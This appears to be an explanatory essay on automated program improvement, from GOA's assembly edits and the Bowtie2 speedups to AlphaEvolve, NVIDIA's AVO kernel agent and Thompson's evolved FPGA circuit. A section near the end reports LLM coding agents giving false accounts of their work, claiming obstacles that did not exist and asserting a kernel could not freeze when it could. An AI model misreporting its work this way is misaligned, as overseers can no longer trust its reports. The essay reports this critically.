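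In vips, the image-processing program, the Intel version used 20.3 per cent less energy. It executed 30 per cent fewer instructions but had 20 times as many cache misses, a trade that a programmer who had learned to avoid cache misses would probably never have tried. In the Intel energy model, one cache miss uses about as much energy as 145 instructions, but the trade can still save energy if misses were rare to begin with. Leaving aside any change in running time, it breaks even when the original program had about one miss for every 9,000 instructions.

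Part of the improvement in vips is easy to understand, because one edit deletes an unnecessary call to a routine that fills an area of memory with zeros. For many of the other changes, Schulte and colleagues found the assembly text uninformative and used profiling tools, which count events while a program runs. These counts can show that a program executes fewer instructions but has more cache misses, but they don't identify which edits are responsible.

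### Seven lines of Bowtie2

Random edits to source code can also improve programs substantially, and people find the result easier to read. In *Genetically Improving 50000 Lines of C++*, Langdon and Harman (2012) applied genetic improvement to Bowtie2, a large, widely used program that biologists use to find where short pieces of DNA belong in a reference genome. Speed matters because DNA scanners produce up to a billion such pieces in a run. The evolved version was 70 times faster on average, and its matches were very slightly better. A later account, *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, repeats the figure and describes the evolved program as functionally at least as good as the original.

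All of the improvement came from changes to seven lines. Much of the speed-up depended on the data Langdon and Harman had used to tune the program, which was pieces of 36 DNA letters from one type of scanner. The speed-up held for new pieces from the same source. *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* (Langdon, 2015) then tested the program on eight public benchmarks with pieces of 100 to 400 letters. On average it ran 1.27 times as fast as the original, compared with 70 times on the 36-letter pieces. It also made slightly more mistakes, and correctly matched about 2 per cent fewer of the longest pieces.

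Meanwhile, Bowtie2's developers had made more than 700 changes by hand over two and a half years. Three of the seven evolved changes were among them, and Langdon thinks the developers may not have known that a search had found them first. He added the other four to the new release and again made it faster. He contrasts the years of manual work with about one day of processor time for the search. That comparison is too favorable to the search, because the developers were also pursuing other goals, and their version was up to 4 percentage points more accurate. The overlap suggests that a programmer could have thought of at least three of the changes, which is hard to imagine for the 141 edits in swaptions.

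### Why compilers miss these savings

A compiler may only make changes that preserve a program's meaning for every possible input. To remove the extra loop in blackscholes, it would have to prove that repeating the calculation never changes the result, which ordinary compiler analyses fail to detect. GOA needs no proof and only checks that the tests still pass. This is also how it produced the faster fluidanimate on AMD, which failed 94 per cent of its held-out tests. In some cases, then, the compiler is right to forgo a saving because the change would break the program.

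Compilers can miss even safe improvements. *Multi-objective improvement of software using co-evolution and smart seeding* attributes many missed opportunities to the local nature of compiler optimisations, which can overlook a faster equivalent even when people know one exists. Superoptimisation instead tries many instruction sequences and keeps the fastest one that does the same job. Schulte and colleagues report that the original superoptimiser tested every combination of instructions for programs of up to 14 instructions, and that a later version that searched selectively worked on about the same scale. Lacomis and colleagues point out that longer pieces of code are generally difficult or impossible to verify, so a method that requires proof can't simply be extended to whole programs.

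The compiler also lacks information about the machine. The swaptions edits don't change the program's meaning, but their benefit depends on how a particular processor predicts jumps. Schulte and colleagues consider it impractical for a general compiler to account for this on every possible chip. Energy use also varies from one machine to another. When someone asked LLVM's developers for a setting to optimise it, they recommended the existing settings for speed instead.

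Compilers nevertheless find most of the easy savings. In tests reported in *MAGPIE* (2022), the standard optimisation settings improved MiniSAT, a program that solves logic puzzles, by about 90 per cent. An evolutionary search for better settings gained at most another 12 per cent with the GCC compiler and 3 per cent with Clang. Li, Peeler and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Improvement in the Shackleton Framework for Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences*, evolved the sequence of optimisations that LLVM applies and gained 3.7 per cent on average over its highest standard setting. These searches save less than GOA did on its best programs, but the compiler makes every change, so the result is as trustworthy as other compiled code.

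### Later results

Since GOA and the Bowtie2 experiment, researchers have applied similar edits elsewhere. *GEVO* (2020) describes a search that inserts, deletes and rearranges LLVM-IR instructions in programs for graphics processors. LLVM-IR has stricter rules than assembly, since an instruction may only use values that exist and have the right type. The search therefore repairs the connections between instructions after each edit, and typically 5 to 30 per cent of single mutations yield a valid program.

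PowerGAUGE is a better guide than the original GOA figures to how much energy such edits can save, because its search used real measurements. On PARSEC programs and two much larger applications, Dorn and colleagues saved 14 per cent of the energy on average without any loss in output quality. The average rose to 41 per cent when they accepted errors that a person would tolerate. For a scene in Blender, a program that produces three-dimensional images, the best variant that produced an identical picture saved only 1 per cent, while one that introduced a small, acceptable flaw saved 10 per cent.

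Recent work without language models has brought smaller gains on code that people had already optimised. Langdon and Hanna (April 2026), in *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel SSE SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter*, reported a 2 per cent improvement in 128 lines of C++. The code, which experts had tuned by hand, runs programs for a version of Nordin's genetic programming system and uses special instructions that process several numbers at once. Langdon and Hanna gave a search tool, also called MAGPIE, earlier versions of the code and Intel's documentation as material, and it found the improvement within hours. They scored candidates by the number of instructions executed, which varies less between runs than energy does but is only a substitute for running time. Langdon, Al-Subaihin and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Improvement of LLVM Intermediate Representation*, had earlier searched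 LLVM-IR and made a similar gain of up to 2 per cent on compiler-optimised mapping code from Google and Uber.

Other recent work saved memory by changing settings rather than code. *The gem5 C++ glibc Heap Fitness Landscape* (2025) describes a search on gem5, a simulator of computer hardware with about a million lines of code. Tuning the numbers that control how gem5 obtains memory from the system cut its memory use by 11 per cent with no loss of speed. *gem5/Z3/gcc/Clang/Redis glibc Heap Fitness Landscapes* (2025) extends the method to a theorem prover, two compilers and a database, and reports reductions of 2.4 megabytes in peak memory use. Both papers report that small changes in the settings have more regular effects than researchers commonly assume, which makes good settings easier to find. A changed setting is also fairly easy for the program's maintainers to understand.

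Each of these percentages comes from a different program with a different amount of waste, so they don't form a trend. A 2 per cent improvement in hand-tuned code may be harder to find than a 90 per cent improvement in a benchmark with a redundant loop. Blot and Petke (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties*, reviewed 386 papers on improving speed, energy use and similar qualities, and found that only 40 per cent used a collection of benchmarks. In the rest, researchers tested individual programs they had chosen themselves. Evolutionary methods appeared in 18 per cent of the papers.

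Most searches that edit code are limited because they draw mainly on existing code and choose edits without regard to what the code means. A language model can propose new code that fits its surroundings. In *Large Language Model based Code Completion is an Effective Genetic Improvement Mutation*, Wang, Hanna and Petke compared such mutations with conventional ones that replace existing code. The language model's edits produced the largest speedup on four of five projects, and on each of the five, more of them made the program faster than conventional edits did. Mixing the two kinds gave inconsistent results.

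## Language models as the source of changes

Language models have learned from large amounts of human code, so their edits can have a recognisable purpose, such as sorting only the part of a list that a program needs. The rest of the evolutionary loop can stay much the same. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) points out that the search still evolves code, but edits it as ordinary text.

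Each proposal takes more time and money when a language model writes it, so these searches try far fewer candidates. GOA, without a language model, tested 262,144 variants in one search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of 121 searches with language models, and a typical one produced about 100 programs.

The approach became established with FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system that searched for new mathematical objects and better rules of thumb in algorithms. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor and compares the two. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, showed the model only earlier solutions, and needed millions of proposals from a small model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands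 of proposals from stronger models.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

The user describes the problem in words and supplies a working first program, which can be very crude. Comments in the program mark the blocks that the search may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Getting these inputs right can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and working out which scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

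Each round begins with a prompt. Novikov and colleagues give an illustrative prompt for improving a program that trains a neural network to classify images. It contains an earlier program (79.6 per cent of images classified correctly), the current program (86.2 per cent), their other scores, and a request for an improvement.

The model replies with a short explanation in English and a list of replacements. Each replacement quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the new ones. In the example, one replacement doubles the number of building blocks in the network from three to six. Another changes the method that adjusts the network during training:

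```
old:  return optax.adam(learning_rate)
new:  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

The new method also shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each step. According to the explanation, this is meant to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. GOA's whole-line edits could not have produced this change.

AlphaEvolve then applies the replacements and runs the evaluator. A full evaluation can take hours, so candidates can start with small, quick tests and go on to harder ones only if they do well. The evaluator catches many of the model's mistakes in the code but doesn't check the explanation, so a useful edit gets the same score whether its explanation is right or wrong.

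The program and its scores go into a store that supplies examples for later prompts. A store that kept only the best programs would soon fill with near-copies of one design. AlphaEvolve's store is partly based on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into classes and keeps the best one in each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the properties that define the classes. A 30-line program could then stay in the store alongside a better 200-line one, and the model might later use an idea from the shorter program. The store is also partly based on searches that keep several separate populations, called islands.

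### Gains in mathematics and at Google

The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. It also beat the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

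For this task, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods of multiplying matrices. The evaluator scores the program by the fewest multiplications needed by any method it finds. The evaluator also rounds the numbers in each method to whole or half values, so that the method is exact. Anyone can therefore check the 48-multiplication method by algebra without understanding the program that found it.

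Google DeepMind (2025) also reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel for training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, by finding a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel, by up to 32.5 per cent. It did this by changing low-level GPU instructions that compilers normally optimise and engineers seldom touch, so this result is the closest to GOA's edits.

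AlphaEvolve improved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule runs in Borg, Google's system for managing its machines, and targets "stranded resources". For instance, a machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle. Google Cloud says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google measured the kernel and scheduling figures itself, on internal systems, so they are harder for outsiders to check than the matrix result.

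### An agent in place of the mutation step

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure decides which programs the model sees and when to test its proposals. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, March 2026) leaves these decisions to the model. It replaces the whole mutation step with a coding agent, a language model (here Claude Opus 4.6) that can edit files, run commands and read documents. The agent can compare earlier versions, consult the chip's manuals, and compile, measure and revise a draft many times before submitting it. AVO keeps a new version only if its results are correct and it is at least as fast as the best so far. The main experiment had a single line of descent, so it kept little of the population used in the original evolutionary loop.

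The task was attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much each part of a text should influence every other part. Engineers had spent months tuning attention for the B200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The two strongest kernels were in cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed library, and FlashAttention-4, which is open source. In seven days without human help, the agent tried more than 500 directions, many of which failed or brought no improvement, and produced 40 versions.

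The final kernel reached up to 1,668 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second). For causal attention, where each position in a text can draw only on earlier ones, it was 0.4 to 3.5 per cent faster than cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. For non-causal attention, it was about 2 per cent faster than cuDNN on longer texts and about as fast as cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 on shorter ones.

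The search had used the same benchmark, so Chen and colleagues also tested the kernel on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking, most of which the search had never measured. The kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them and faster than cuDNN in 68. Averaged over all 80, it was 3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. This is much better evidence than the search score alone, and a better result than some of GOA's programs achieved on held-out tests.

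AVO works on code in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, with passages in PTX, an assembly-like language. NVIDIA's compiler translates both into the GPU's machine code. The agent therefore writes at a much higher level than Nordin's system did, but like an assembly programmer, it makes many choices about registers, memory and timing.

### How NVIDIA explains the gains

Chen and colleagues analyse three changes in detail, comparing the version that introduced each one with the version just before it.

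| Change | Versions | Gain, non-causal | Gain, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rescale instead of checking first | 19 to 20 | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Overlap two stages of the calculation | 29 to 30 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Redistribute registers | 32 to 33 | 2.1% | about 0% |

Version 20 changed how the kernel handles attention weights. Each weight is proportional to e raised to a score, and large scores would produce unmanageable numbers, so the kernel first subtracts the largest score so far. If that score is 2 and the next block of text contains a 5, the running total is on the wrong scale and the kernel has to multiply it by e⁻³, or about 0.05. Version 19 checked whether this multiplication was needed, while version 20 always multiplies, using 1 when the largest score hasn't changed. This adds some unnecessary arithmetic, but threads on a GPU run in groups, and the check had forced each group to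 synchronise every time. Removing it also allowed the agent to use a faster instruction for keeping memory operations in order.

In version 30, the threads that correct the output start on the result of the first matrix multiplication while the second is still running. Previously, they waited for both to finish.

The last change adjusted three numbers, which set how many registers each kind of thread group receives. Sixteen groups share a budget of 2,048 registers, where a register allocated to a whole group counts once. Version 32 gave 192 to each of the eight groups that compute the weights, 80 to each of the four that correct the output, and 48 to each of the other four. The correcting groups were running out of registers and storing values in slower memory, so version 33 changed the allocations to 184, 88 and 56, which also total 2,048.

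These explanations are far better than any available for the 141 edits in swaptions. Each one covers a delay, how the change removes it and the measured gain. A programmer could use the same ideas in another kernel. But on causal attention, where the finished kernel has its largest lead over FlashAttention-4, the three changes together contributed only about 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues name two other large steps but analyse them in less detail, and they describe the rest as individually small but substantial in total.

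### Other kernel searches of 2026

Several groups have tried to give the model a better idea of what to change. In *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model first lists possible changes in words, such as "Resolve bank conflicts via padding", and ranks them. The search then makes several attempts to write code for the most promising one, so that it doesn't discard a good idea because of a small coding mistake. Averaged over several kernels, the resulting code ran 2.1 times as fast as code from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. In a later comparison with equal running times, Chen and colleagues found that AVO beat K-Search by about 31 per cent.

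In *KernelBrain*, Che and Peng (2026) include in each prompt the current code, its measured speed, an analysis of what is slowing it down, the results of earlier rounds and a hint from an expert. They tested the first candidates for six tasks and found that, for attention, the best scored 30.9 times as high as the worst. They also warn that changing one line of a kernel can greatly affect its speed, and can determine whether it is correct.

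*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a simpler system, in which an agent edits one file. The system keeps the edit if the kernel passes its tests and becomes more than 1 per cent faster. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The published results include a kernel 5.29 times as fast as PyTorch's standard one. But the results table labels the kernels as the system's "starters", the hand-supplied programs from which a search begins, so the figures may not show what the search adds.

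In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for autonomous agents. They built an agent in the style of AVO, with profiling tools, documentation and a memory of lessons learned, and asked it to write an attention kernel that used no outside libraries. The kernel stopped getting faster at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, the version for the previous generation of chips. All but one of the agent's 313 recorded candidates were correct, and they interpret this as a sign that it never tried risky changes.

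Their alternative, KernelSeek, relies on a person to ask short questions when the agent gets stuck. It reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same tests. Once, asking which cases were slowest revealed that several still ran on the slow original code. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of questions, because each system was run only once and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related task. The final kernels averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times that of FlashAttention-4 on much broader sets of tests. Against the fastest kernel available for each test, including cuDNN's, the advantage fell to 10 and 7 per cent respectively.

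### Names, comments and short programs

The code from these searches looks like code that people write. In AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication, one new step has the comment "Add noise to the target tensor (robustness)" and stores its result in a variable called noisy_target_tensor. A reader who knows the field can see what the step does and why it might be there.

The search can also leave a useful history. K-Search records the intention behind each change, and AVO saves each version with its score. AutoKernel edits only one file, which keeps changes small enough to examine separately. Users can also make a search favour readable code. In AlphaEvolve, they can ask a language model to grade the simplicity of each candidate, then add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fail.

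FunSearch's programs are the best example of readable evolved code, because they were short and built their solutions from scratch. Such a program also describes what it builds. A list of the even numbers below a million has half a million entries, whereas a program that generates them fits on one line and makes the pattern obvious. Novikov and colleagues suspect that building from scratch suits highly symmetrical solutions, for which the programs tend to be shorter.

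For less symmetrical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs instead. Each program started from the best solution found so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Several different programs often contributed to the final solution in turn, some good at large early gains and others at fine adjustments. Reading the last program doesn't explain how to build the solution, and reading all of them may explain only how the search found it.

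Kernels are also hard to understand because the reason for a line can lie in the compiler or the chip, and clear names don't help much with that. A reader of AVO's source code can see the numbers 184, 88 and 56, but needs the chip's register budget and the profiler's measurements to understand why they are better than 192, 80 and 48. Che and Peng point out that a small edit to the source, such as a different block size, can change how the compiler uses registers and memory in ways that aren't obvious.

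### How much the programs grow

A program can also be hard to understand because of its length, even when its lines are readable. KernelSeek's kernel for the previous generation of chips has about 3,600 lines, and its Blackwell kernel has about 10,200. They are long partly because the task required them to work without libraries and handle many kinds of input. Still, checking the Blackwell kernel means reading at least 500 times as much code as checking a FunSearch function.

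AlphaEvolve's matrix program grew by a net 150 lines over 15 mutations, an average of ten lines per mutation, judging by the line numbers in the published changes. The evolved part of the file had originally ended at about line 120. The number of adjustable settings rose from 2 to 13.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured growth more systematically, in searches by four systems with five language models. In mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a typical search was 1.33 times as long as the first one and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In programming-contest tasks, neither length nor the number of constants changed much, but those searches started from programs that were already long. This growth is modest, and the added constants may matter more to a reader than the added lines, because the reader can't tell from the program why a constant is, for example, 0.99993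 rather than 0.99992.

Often the only reason for a constant's value is that it scored better. Changes to such numbers were the most common type of edit in these searches. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical tasks and tuned their constants with a standard statistical method, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the search's final result. The later part of a search may therefore add little new design for a reader to understand.

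Other evidence on code growth is mixed. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that language models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes makes the algorithm worse. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) calls this tendency bloat, and reports that controlling it made the code easier to interpret and the search more effective. But *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), which evolved programs to control machines, got shorter code from a longer search. Raising the number of calls to the model from 45 to 200 cut the program from 80 lines to 59 and increased its success rate from 40 to 70 per cent. Code therefore doesn't always grow, and a search may remove redundant code if it runs long enough.

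An evolved program's history can be confusing even when its length is stable. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the lines added in a typical search were identical to lines deleted from the program's ancestors, usually about five rounds earlier. They also reran each of the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times. The new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score but were almost never identical to the original program. Many details of an evolved program may therefore exist only because the model happened to write them that way.

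### Reasons that nobody has tested

A clear comment in the code can still be wrong. Pelleriti and colleagues show an edit to a program that repeatedly restarts a random search. The old version made 35 restarts, with a comment that the number had been increased to escape poor solutions. The new version makes 25, with a comment that this balances the number of restarts against the length of each run. The score went up, but the edit also changed several other constants and deleted an entire phase of the program, so the improvement doesn't confirm either comment.

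Removing a change and measuring again tests the stated reason for it. Chen and colleagues came close to this by comparing neighbouring versions of their kernel, which shows what a change contributed when the agent made it, but not what it contributes to version 40, because later changes may have made it unnecessary or more important. For example, they note that the correcting threads benefited from extra registers because the overlap introduced in version 30 had made those threads critical to the overall speed. GOA's minimisation did test edits in the finished program. The same test is harder to apply here, because an agent may write new code that depends on an earlier change, so removing that change could break the kernel.

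Oliaro and colleagues have the most direct evidence that an agent's explanations can be false. In one case, their AVO-style agent recorded in its memory that the number of registers made further progress impossible, although FlashAttention-3 did not have this problem. Later sessions reused the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. KernelSeek's agent made similar claims. It once insisted that its kernel could not freeze, but a debugger later showed that it could. In another case it attributed a kernel's low speed to a shortage of registers, and a second language model assigned to check such claims accepted this explanation twice. When a person asked whether the limit was real, the agent looked again and raised the speed from 0.84 to about 0.95 times that of the kernel it was trying to match.

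## A circuit evolved on a real chip

Every program in the previous sections ran on hardware that treats voltages as ones and zeros. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran an evolutionary search on a chip whose cells could produce any voltage physically possible for them. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the result, a circuit that distinguishes two tones although it has no clock to time them with. Thompson and a colleague later explained most of the design, though popular accounts often present it as something nobody can explain.

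### The chip and the task

The chip was an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), in which bits in memory determine what each logic cell does and how the cells connect. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 cells on a Xilinx XC6216. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. No setting of those bits could damage the chip, because its internal connections carry signals in only one direction. The search therefore didn't need any of the checks that FINCH makes on bytecode.

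The input was a square wave, which switches back and forth between a high and a low voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not supply a clock, which would have let the circuit count ticks between one rise of the wave and the next, or a resistor and a capacitor, which together take a known time to charge. Either would have made the task easy. A cell passes on a signal within about 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000,000 and 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought that 100 such cells could not distinguish the two frequencies.

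### Scoring a voltage

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each new generation consisted of the previous generation's best string, unchanged, and 49 offspring. On average, the best string produced twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover occurred with probability 0.7, and each offspring received an average of 2.7 mutations.

To test a string, the computer loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. A separate circuit, an integrator, added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

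```
fitness = | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings)
          − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

k1 = 1/30730.746      k2 = 1/30527.973
```

A circuit that merely copies its input to its output gives readings of about 30,731 for one tone and 30,528 for the other, because of small effects in the measurement. When k1 and k2 were both 1, this difference of less than 1 per cent gave such circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. The odd constants were calibrated to prevent this by making each sum come to 5, so that the score is zero.

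Thompson had also tried a simpler test of only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, but those experiments failed. With the integrator, a slightly higher average voltage on one tone raised a circuit's score, so the search could proceed by very small improvements, which Friedberg's all-or-nothing test did not allow.

Each test took about five seconds, so the run of 5,000 generations, or some 250,000 tests, took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project while it ran.

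### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope on the output pin displayed the best circuit's behaviour throughout the run.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with tiny, very fast oscillations on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
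| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches on the 10 kHz output |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The oscillations at generation 220 were faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage wavered slightly below its normal high level. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and digital designers follow rules that give its output time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything reads it. The search did not enforce those rules. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer.

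Progress was also less direct than one might assume from the rising score. The steady 1 kHz output of generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400, and by generation 2,800 the output levels for the two tones had swapped. The swap did not lower the score, because the score is an absolute difference.

### Thirty-two cells

Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 and looked for the parts that mattered. He first traced every wired path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and repeated the fitness test. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another.

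The procedure resembles the minimisation of GOA's edits, and noise caused similar trouble. Clamping certain cells in the top-left corner one at a time did too little harm for the test to detect, but clamping them all together did noticeable harm. When checking those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

In the end 32 cells remained. Several of them could not affect the output through any wired path, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. For most of these, clamping caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Another cell, in the bottom-right corner, had two working signals passing through it, but its own output went nowhere. Clamping that output degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

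### Other temperatures, another part of the chip

The finished circuit could do more than the test required. At the temperature of the original run, about 31°C at the chip's case, its output was steady and high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz, and steady and low below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output pulsed, and it spent more time low as the frequency fell.

Heating or cooling the chip shifted these limits. Thompson put a 60-watt bulb next to it, which raised the case to 43°C, and the output for 10 kHz began to drop briefly to 0 volts. On a cool evening with the laboratory windows open, the case fell to 23.5°C and the 1 kHz output began to pulse high. The circuit was perfect over the 10°C range in which it had evolved. By Thompson's measurements, it got gradually worse outside that range but was still right most of the time at both extremes he tried. *The Surprising Creativity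 of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes the circuit more starkly, as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

He then loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect behaviour. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original corner, its best circuit again got worse and another one worked perfectly. In each region, a circuit's same 1,800 bits configured slightly different transistors and wires.

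As a remedy, he planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's peculiarities would do badly. He later created such a set-up and called it the Evolvatron, according to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*.

### What the later analysis found

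Thompson later investigated the circuit with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, and they made a lot of progress in understanding how it worked. Retellings usually leave this out. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, a popular account from Christ's College, Cambridge, says the team couldn't work out how the circuit functioned. It also counts 37 components, five of them unconnected, while Thompson's paper has 32 cells in all.

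Thompson and Layzell began by drawing the 32 cells as an ordinary logic diagram, assuming for the time being that each one behaved digitally. The diagram contained several loops, in which a signal returns to the gate it started from. Such loops can oscillate, and digital design rules forbid them without a clock. But an AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 whatever arrives on the other, so it can cut a loop. They found that a high input to the circuit sets off a chain of such gates. Within 20 nanoseconds, the chain cuts every loop in two of the circuit's three parts, called A and B, and all the gates in those parts settle at fixed values. Part C, which supplies the output, then holds its last value.

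Next they examined the output and found that it changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit responded correctly even to a single pulse. A 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time and a 1 kHz wave for 500. The output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, and the decision took about 200 nanoseconds.

The circuit appears to do nothing for more than 99.9 per cent of even the shorter pulse, yet immediately afterwards its output depends on how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell therefore looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no changes, although some probes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour. They also used two spare cells to build a detector for pulses too brief to show up outside the chip, and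 it detected none.

The researchers simulated the circuit on a computer, but the simulation never worked, whatever time delays and stray capacitances they gave it. They then built the circuit from separate small chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates, and that version did not work either. The circuit evidently relied on some property of the original chip that neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version had.

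Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors. They went back through the run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

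The same kind of oscillation drives the final circuit. When the input falls, part A is released and starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse that just ended. Parts B and C use the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation to set a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. The stage depends on the exact delays of the signals travelling from A to B and C, and the puzzling unwired cells all lie on or beside those signals' paths. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells on the chip, so the unwired cells fine-tune the delays.

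They could not establish how part A retains the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden signals, interference between two fast oscillations, self-heating, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also describe stray capacitance only as a possible cause.

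Even so, the analysis showed that the circuit is very unlikely to drift slowly into failure. A circuit with loops might run correctly for days and then change its behaviour, which a five-second test could not detect. This one returns to the same fixed state every time its input goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second on either tone.

A related circuit has been fully explained, mainly because it evolved in simulation. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes this circuit, a 4 kHz oscillator that Thompson evolved using 100 simulated gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It produces two fast oscillations at nearly the same frequency, which drift in and out of step 4,000 times a second. In a simulation, an analyst can inspect any point without disturbing the rest, and the circuit can't use any physical effect that the programmer left out.

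### A radio by accident

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard partly because the inside of an FPGA is so hard to reach with test equipment. It is a board of programmable switches into which a researcher plugs ordinary components, in this case ten transistors. He used it to evolve oscillators with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set such a frequency with a capacitor, and again he supplied none. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function, where a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency:

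```
fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)    if f > 60 Hz
fitness = a                                                        otherwise
```

The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency, since it equals 1 only if all 20 samples are equal. Layzell also rewarded strong signals, even if they were only noise, because transistor networks rarely oscillate by chance and earlier runs without this reward had made no progress.

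Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some of the other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the resulting signal was steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the sensitive input a radio needs. Layzell's partial credit had made this possible, since a circuit that amplified noise already scored something and picking up any steady signal improved its score.

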